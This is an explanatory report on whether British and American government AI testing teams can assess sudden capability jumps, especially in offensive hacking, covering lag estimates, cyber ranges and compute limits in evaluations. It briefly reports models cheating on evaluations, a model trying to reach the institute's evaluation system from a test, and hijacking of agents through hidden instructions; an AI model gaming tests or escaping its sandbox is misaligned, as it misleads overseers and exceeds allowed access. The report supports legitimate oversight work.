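# Can governments assess a sudden AI advance in time? Standing technical capacity in Britain and the United States

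## What are these government teams, and what are they meant to guard against?

Since 2023 a handful of governments have kept permanent teams of specialists who test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advise officials on what those systems can do. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI for short, both before and after its name changed in autumn 2026). Each is part of an ordinary government department. Neither is a regulator, and both rely on the companies whose products they test to cooperate.

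The teams work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are anything the developer adds to stop people from using the model for harm. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In a briefing, NIST (2026) sorted CAISI's evaluations by purpose. Some measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, while others test for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology that an attacker could use. CAISI also runs quick assessments of new Chinese models, and tests how easily an outsider can turn an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) against its user.

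Most developers of frontier models let customers use a model over the internet but keep its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, on machines they control. A government that wants to test such a model before release needs the developer to grant it access, known as pre-deployment access. When CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had still not released. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power, including a government team, can run it without permission. But attackers get the model on the same day as the government, and the developer cannot take it back.

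### Light rules and the time they need

The danger that concerns these teams comes from iterative regulation, a common way of governing new technology in which governments act lightly at first, watch what happens, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. There is a good case for this, because legislators who write detailed rules for something they barely understand will probably forbid harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and will find the mistakes hard to undo. The British government took this approach in a March 2023 white paper. It asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI, gave those principles no new legal force, and left legislation for later.

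American policy has taken a similar approach, with less talk of later adjustment. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security questions. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to their models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

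All this assumes that progress is incremental, in other words that capabilities grow slowly enough for the rules to catch up. Suppose officials need eighteen months to notice a new danger, agree on a response and bring it into force. If AI models take four years to go from useless to dangerous at, say, breaking into power companies, an iterative regulator has time to spare. If they take six months, the rule arrives a year late. In general the approach works only where

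*D* > *L*,

with *D* the time from the first sign of a capability to the point where it can do serious harm, and *L* the time that officials need to respond. Faster progress shrinks *D*. So does inattention, since a sign that nobody in government can read gives no warning at all.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that comes faster than a given institution had planned for. An advance that a laboratory has expected for a year may therefore still be a jump for a government ministry.

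### Assumption-based planning

Military planners faced a version of this problem at the end of the Cold War. The US Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, largely by extending current trends into a most likely future, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, had been developing an alternative. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) advised planners to start with the assumptions behind an existing plan and ask which might fail.

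In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. An assumption that is both is the most likely source of a nasty surprise. Dewar's example is a dinner for two, which depends on the other person being free that evening. That assumption is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday but much less so for a first date.

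After finding such an assumption, the planner looks for signposts, which are events or thresholds that show it is weakening. The planner also chooses hedging actions, which are steps to take now to limit the harm if the assumption fails. Dewar distinguishes these from shaping actions, which try to prevent that failure. If your car is unreliable, taking it to the garage before the dinner is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is a hedge.

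Dewar and his colleagues describe a larger example, in which Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to leave no more than 35 per cent of the market to Soviet suppliers. Shell's planners imagined that the Soviet Union might reform and the limit might end. Their signposts included the rise of particular reformers, among them Mikhail Gorbachev. They also hedged by working to lower the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the day. When oil prices fell, Dewar and his colleagues write, Shell could buy reserves at half of what they had cost six months earlier.

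Stories like this are most of the evidence for the method. Dewar admits that surprises that never happened are difficult to count, and the 1993 report doesn't claim to prove that the method works either. Assumption-based planning is better treated as a disciplined way to ask questions than as a technique with a measured success rate.

One of its questions matters a great deal for AI. No organisation can pursue every hedge, so planners need to decide which ones cannot wait. Dewar and colleagues have the planner ask whether there will be warning before the assumption fails. If the warning will be longer than the hedge takes to work, the hedge can wait until the warning comes. If it will be shorter, the organisation should consider starting now. If no warning is likely, the planner asks whether the organisation could still act quickly enough after the failure. If not, that is also a reason to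 start early.

### Standing technical capacity as a hedge

In Dewar's terms, slow progress is a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption of iterative regulation. A signpost might be a new model passing a test that officials had expected no model to pass for years. A shaping action would be an international agreement to slow development. The hedges are whatever a government would badly want when the assumption fails but could not get in time if it only started then.

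Standing technical capacity is a hedge of this sort. It consists of the specialists, computing power, tests and access agreements that a government keeps ready before it needs them. Specialists come first, because someone has to run the tests and judge whether a poor score is due to a weak model or a bad test. Computing power is necessary because a thorough evaluation puts a model through many tasks, some of them long. The British institute, for instance, has priority use of public supercomputers.

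The tests take longer to build than an outsider might expect. To find out whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software from scratch. According to NIST, it then had language models write thousands of realistic user files and data points to fill the replica. A team could hardly begin that work in the week of a worrying release. The remaining part is access, and the government also does better to settle those terms beforehand, when neither side is in a hurry.

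Governments can leave many decisions about AI until later. Dewar and colleagues use the example of a picnic under a doubtful sky. The organisers should clear a room indoors and put the barbecue under the eaves before any rain falls, but nobody needs to carry the table inside until the first drops. Similarly, a government need not decide today how it would restrict a model that does not exist, but it does need people who could assess what the model was capable of when the time came.

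A standing team can also watch the signposts. Dewar and his colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous, genuine and preferably hard to fake, and they advised planners to decide early who would monitor them. A developer's launch announcement is a poor signpost because the company has a product to sell. The government's own test results are harder to distort, though it is still possible. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher.

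### The British institute

The UK government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair soon afterwards. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. Hogarth is still the chair.

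The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and conducts and funds research into ways to address those risks. Besides weapons and hacking, it is concerned with whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of systems that do not, and how far a model could, without help, carry out AI research, copy itself or manipulate people.

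### The American centre

The American body began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that national security had long been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The centre stayed within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and continued to test models.

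CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, becoming CAISSI, presumably because of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the following day. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same systems that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, whereas most writing about AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far more able than any human being.

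The centre's duties have changed much less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins its list of duties in nearly the same words as the Commerce Department's 2025 list, which was reproduced by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows science policy. The centre is the main point of contact in government for companies that want their models tested. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems, and in summer 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. To draw on expertise it lacks, the centre chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security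 Agency and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security.

The American remit differs from the British one in two ways. First, CAISI must represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which fits poorly with its job of finding flaws in that technology. Second, its list of risks does not name the danger that AI systems might conduct their own research or escape human control, which UK AISI studies openly. The words "such as" leave CAISI room to look into this danger, but a team explicitly told to watch for that kind of advance is more likely to have a test ready when it comes.

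Neither body can license a model, delay its release or order a company to withdraw it. UK AISI tests and advises, while ministers and regulators make the decisions. CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. The teams therefore guard against only part of the failure, because one might discover in time that a model is dangerous and still have to persuade a minister, Congress or the developer to act. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responding to Lutnick's announcement of the 2025 change. Carson welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission and urged lawmakers to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority". The duties that NIST lists under the centre's newest name include no power to compel a developer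 to do anything.

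## Why would a permanent team help if AI advanced suddenly?

A government that already employs testers saves the months it would otherwise spend finding them. Those months matter only if three conditions hold. First, as with any of Dewar's hedges, the preparation must take longer than the warning allows, or it could wait until the warning came. Second, much of the work must be possible before anyone knows which model or danger is coming, or the permanent team would have no head start. Third, officials who learn of the danger sooner must be able to do something useful with the extra time. Events in 2026 can help check this reasoning, mostly in hacking, where the measurements are best.

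### The deadline

Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models, whose developers can monitor use, refuse requests and ban customers. Those controls don't work once the same ability appears in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The time between the two is therefore roughly how long people have to prepare.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most useful estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suited to someone like a data analyst and the hardest to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated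 computer network for practising attacks) where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model nearly seven months older. These results put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

Estimates of general ability are similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

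Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, and UK AISI published its first technical results thirteen months later, on 20 May 2024. Testing began sooner, since the institute's progress report of 5 February 2024 lists pre-deployment testing among the work it had started since October, six to ten months after the announcement. If a government with no team began building one on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, and took even the shortest of these times, its testers would start work at about the time an open-weight copy reached attackers.

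An existing team can be far quicker. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is dated 23 July in Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026). Within a week of the release, and before anyone could download the model, officials in both countries had found that it was well behind the leading closed models at hacking.

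With the officials' response time *L* split into two parts, a warning is useful where

*a* + *b* < *T*,

with *a* the time to assess the model, *b* the time to act on the result, and *T* the time until the ability spreads beyond any developer's control. If *T* is 4 to 7 months and *a* is one week, almost the whole period is left for action. If *a* is 13 months, nothing is left, however quickly officials move.

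This comparison overstates the standing team's advantage. Nobody in Britain had built such a body before 2023, and a country starting today could use the testing software that UK AISI has since released for free, starting with its Inspect framework in April 2024. Under the shorter deadline, it would still have to produce results within two months to leave officials two months to act. The Kimi K3 assessment was also quick partly because it was limited. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the agencies ran only selected tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI's fuller study of GLM-5.2 cites Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so it appeared at least a month after the model. Taking a month would still leave officials three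 months or more to act.

The deadline has weaknesses too. It starts at public release, but a developer may have been using the model internally for some time before then. It also applies only to hacking, and UK AISI warned against extending it to other abilities. For example, someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, so harm might take longer.

UK AISI also cautioned that a lag measured during ordinary progress might not hold after a jump. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest rises in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had not caught up with them, but its successor GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came much closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench,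 GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Those results suggest a lag of only four months.

Anthropic sells closed models and may gain if people fear open ones, so other measurements are useful. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's hacking index and finds a longer lag of six to seven months. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the results followed a progression Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. Irregular also found that remembered code had contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful bug-hunting runs it reviewed, so a model can look skilled when it is partly recalling the answer. Recall might also raise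 scores on ExploitBench, because the vulnerabilities it uses are public. Still, the measured lags all fall between four and eight months, and the April jump seems to have spread about as fast as ordinary progress does.

### Preparing for a model that does not exist yet

A permanent team can prepare tests for a model before anyone knows what it will be able to do. For example, UK AISI built a cyber range called Zero Energy after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Zero Energy simulates a company with valuable research, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated defences on its machines. The builders deliberately planted no route through it. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to obtain the credentials of the administrator who controls the research systems.

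The range took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security.

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, on the range from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, and UK AISI published the results on 1 December. If the institute had only started designing the range on 10 November, it would have finished around 10 April 2027. The NCSC assumes that open-weight models follow the frontier by 4 to 6 months, so a comparable open-weight model would be expected between mid-March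 and mid-May. The institute would therefore have been running its first test at about the time attackers were getting the ability.

Tests become less useful as models improve, however. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the institute's older hacking suite on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. A government therefore needs to keep people who can build new ones. Staff, software and agreements with developers stay useful for longer than tests do, which is a good reason to prefer a permanent team to a single well-funded project.

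Preparation also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. A test range for hacking won't help if the next sudden advance is in an unrelated field, but the people who built it could probably write a new test sooner than a ministry could recruit people to do so.

### What officials can do with the time

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day they came out. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, addressed all organisations, not only security specialists. He advised them to take systems off the internet if they did not need to be there, fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, and practise recovering from an attack. Help Net Security quotes his view that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their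 own. He also said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, because the range had no human defenders.

Haigh admitted that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But it had become more urgent. A company that has put off replacing an old server for years may replace it if it thinks it has only a few months.

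That is a gain only if people act, and it is too early to know who has followed the December advice. Many of the people who would have to act are already busy. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of serious software flaws that came to light in October, which some people called "Black October", and cites reporting that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but it also leaves those specialists less time for the next warning.

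Part of the NCSC's 4 to 6 months had passed before the warning came, because GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that also solved Zero Energy, had been out since September. Counting from September, open-weight models would reach this level between January and March 2027, which left organisations one to three months from 1 December. Haigh said only that open-weight models would probably reach it during 2027.

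### How sudden is progress?

A capability jump can be a break in the trend, where a model does much better than earlier progress suggested it would. The term also covers progress that stays on trend, and so wouldn't surprise a good forecaster, but moves faster than laws, budgets and hiring.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, contains evidence of both. The institute estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80 per cent reliability, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above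 both trends.

Even without those two models, the trend was fast enough to defeat a slow government. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose again that officials need 18 months to bring a rule into force. In that time, the horizon grows almost fivefold if it doubles every 8 months, and about fourteenfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

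It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the trend, because they came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, the models did so well that the institute could not calculate a horizon at all. It left open whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It found that the 4.7-month estimate was fairly stable, since leaving out any single earlier model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, a research non-profit.

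Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, by about 14 points a year. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. A sceptic could argue that governments don't need a standing team if progress is steady, because they can use the trend to predict when they will need testers and hire them in time.

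The trend line is a poor guide to any one danger, though. An index that averages many abilities can rise steadily while one of them jumps, as hacking seems to have done in April. Steady growth can also be fast. Even if the length of task a model could handle doubled only every 8 months, it would triple in the 13 months between Britain's announcement and its first published results. Steady progress therefore does not guarantee enough warning to build a team. Keeping the trend line up to date also requires, in practice, employing people to test models year after year.

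The specialists also failed to predict how fast AI would advance in 2026. UK AISI had expected that no model released that year would solve the Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then solved the range in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, with a median of 15.4 hours. The institute had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

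Some of this suddenness may come from the test. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected servers more directly than the builders had intended. An attack also counts as solved only if all of it works, which can make gradual improvement look abrupt. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step had to work first time, a model that succeeded at 90 per cent of steps would complete the attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03), while one that succeeded at 99 per cent would complete it about 73 per cent of the time. Real models can retry a step or find a way round it, so the actual figures will differ. But a company under attack cares about whether the break-in is completed, and the likelihood of that really can rise this steeply.

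AI capabilities can also jump without a product launch. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete a range called Cooling Tower. The institute has also found that letting a model use more computing power during a test can change how fast the frontier appears to move. A government that tested each product only once, at launch, would miss such changes.

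General AI progress looks fast but fairly steady, while progress in hacking has probably sped up. The December results make it less likely that April was a one-off, though passing a cyber range and extending a time horizon are different measurements.

### Advances too fast for any team

The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a test that it expected to last. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. If models can already pass a test by the time it is ready, paying people to build tests may seem futile.

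But a test is still useful if a model passes it on the first day. Officials wanted to know whether a model could break into a well-protected network without help, and they found out. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also suggest that the newer models were better, and not merely that the range was easy.

A standing team would not help if an AI ability spread so fast that officials could not act even on an immediate answer. Suppose that organisations need three months to improve their defences, and that a new team needs six to produce its first results, which is faster than Britain managed. If the ability spreads in less than about three months, even a government with a standing team is too late. If it takes more than nine, a government could build its team after the warning and still be in time. A standing team matters when the ability takes between three and nine months to spread, and the measured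 lag of 4 to 7 months is within that range. If organisations need eight months instead of three, that lag is too short even with a standing team.

The objection is right about the most extreme jumps, and it may be right about milder ones if the response is slow. A standing team cuts assessment time but does not directly make a hospital replace its servers faster. Hospitals can still get some protection when the full response would come too late. One that disconnects its most exposed machines in the first fortnight is safer than one that has heard nothing, even if the rest of the work takes a year.

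### False assurance

A well-known testing body might also make people less careful. A minister who can point to an institute may feel less need to legislate, and a company may treat a mild test result as a reason to delay its own security work. This effect is hard to verify, because nobody can observe how the same minister would have behaved without the institute.

A busy official might have wrongly concluded from the Kimi K3 assessment that open-weight models were not yet an urgent problem. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder. TechInformed reports that K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

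A good test result is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a bad result is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have given the model too little computing power or poor tools. UK AISI described even the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A high score can also mislead, because models may cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026.

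The risk is a reason to report results carefully, and it would largely remain if the government stopped testing and relied on developers' announcements. Testers can state the conditions of each test, avoid calling a model safe because it failed to complete an attack, and say how long a finding is likely to hold. In December, the NCSC similarly told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Findings about particular models can go out of date much sooner. GLM-5.3 came out less than six weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, and on Anthropic's figures it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at the kind of attack that K3 had never completed.

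## What does it take to assess a new model quickly?

A warning about a model is most useful in the weeks before the next model makes the warning out of date. To produce one, a testing team has to learn that the model exists, agree access to it, connect it to a secure test system and choose the tests. The team then has to get the model to show its full ability, check the records of what it did, compare the results with those of human experts and earlier models, and brief officials. A permanent team can do much of this work before the model exists, but some of it can't begin until the model arrives.

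### Before the first test

A team learns of an open-weight model when the developer publishes it, but usually depends on the developer for advance notice of a closed one. The team can decide beforehand which kinds of models are worth assessing. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or pass the best existing ones, and used the computing power used to train a model as a rough guide. This guide is convenient because it requires no testing, but it could miss an improved version of an existing model, such as the later version of Mythos Preview.

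Testers need access to a model without the filters that developers usually add to block dangerous requests, because those filters can hide what the model is able to do. As a trusted tester, UK AISI can switch them off. Testers also want to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but they can't always do so. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because the testers lacked full access to those models' reasoning.

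A team can negotiate general terms in advance, but it still has to wait for the model itself. In July, UK AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot AI had published the parameters, and hiring more testers would not have made Moonshot publish them sooner.

A secure connection matters because a model that is good at hacking can endanger the people testing it. UK AISI runs its cyber ranges on virtual machines, simulated computers that it keeps separate from the rest of its systems. It can build these before a model arrives, but a more capable model may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. In one test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In October 2026 UK AISI described recent changes to the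 security of its evaluations and said it still had work to do.

Choosing tests is quick if the tests exist. UK AISI's staff spent thousands of hours building its first suites. By July 2026 its hacking suite had 96 tasks that each test a particular skill, and it also had several cyber ranges. If a new model is suddenly good at something the team has no test for, this step could take several months instead of an afternoon.

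### A test built in advance

The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, is a good example of a test a team can have ready. It simulates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords or other credentials, and move from machine to machine. A model could be good at each of these skills and still lose track of the plan halfway through, which separate short tasks would not reveal.

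The builders grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by the share of steps completed, so a model that completes 16 steps scores 0.5 even though its attack failed. The institute typically gives a leading model ten runs, averages the number of steps completed, and separately reports how many runs reached the end. Partial credit lets it compare models even when none can finish.

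But the steps come in order, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 can't be tested on step 20. The institute had this problem with Cooling Tower, its range for attacks on industrial equipment. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The institute therefore learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial machinery.

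Neither UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview nor its study of open-weight models explains how UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of the narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, which it admits could be too high or too low. If the 20-hour figure is also an expert estimate, it could be some way off. An error would change how many hours of skilled work a successful attack represents, but not any model's score, which depends only on the steps completed.

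The range is also easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, because nobody is monitoring it and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that a model able to finish The Last Ones can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has gained access.

### Getting the model to show its full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test by giving it tools, instructions and enough computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that testers need to experiment to find the set-up in which a model does best. They can write the software and a standard set of instructions beforehand, but they need the model itself to find out which tools it uses well and how long it can work before it stops making progress.

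Computing power is the easiest part of elicitation to study, because testers can raise the limit and see what happens. In early July 2026 UK AISI published a briefing on this, *More compute, more capability*, based largely on the paper by McFadyen and colleagues. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the briefing's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

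The main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long for a model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the rest it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The analysis also included earlier hacking results from 10 models on 71 narrow tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

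The table gives the average gain from raising the limit above the one that published tests usually use.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
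| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 tasks. The briefing gives a more striking figure for the two software benchmarks, a rise of about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that rise seems to come within the token limits that testers of software skills already use. A government would miss little by copying those limits, but a lot by giving every model only 1 million tokens.

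The extra computing power improved the models' results in hacking. About 8 per cent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. All 10 models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores understated their ability.

Cheap tests go wrong in a predictable direction, because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is roughly

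*C* ∝ *h*^*k*,

with *C* the tokens required, *h* the human time, and *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A low limit stops the model first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that matter most when officials want to know whether it can carry out a whole attack. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

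The effect on the time horizon is large. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could do hacking tasks that would take an expert roughly two hours, with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. An official who saw only the lower estimate might greatly underestimate how much work the models could do for an attacker. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than it sounds. In May, the longest task in the suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends a fitted curve beyond the tasks themselves.

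The token limit also changes how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A team that always tests with a low limit will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last.

More computing power helps on some tasks but not others, and the institute suspects that it helps most where a model can check its own work. When models could keep trying on Humanity's Last Exam, their scores rose by 25.2 percentage points if they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 if they did not. An attacker often gets this feedback automatically, since a break-in either works or fails, while somebody trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. The hacking results, which all come from tests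 with feedback, may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power a biology test needs.

Thorough tests become expensive quickly. In March 2026 UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks. If a doubling adds 3 percentage points, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens takes 10 million more tokens, while going from 40 million to 80 million takes 40 million more for the same gain. The institute has released a tool that stops testing where the results are precise or stable enough, and it is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

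Testers cannot always save time by replacing one long attempt with many short ones on separate machines. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total number of tokens among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This helped on average, but generally less for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the short attempts than with one long one. As models get better at sustained work, testers may need to let more of them run without interruption.

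### Checking the records

After the runs, testers read the transcripts, which record each step of what a model wrote and did, to check whether a failure came from the model or from a flaw in the test, and whether a success was real. IFP notes that this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning.

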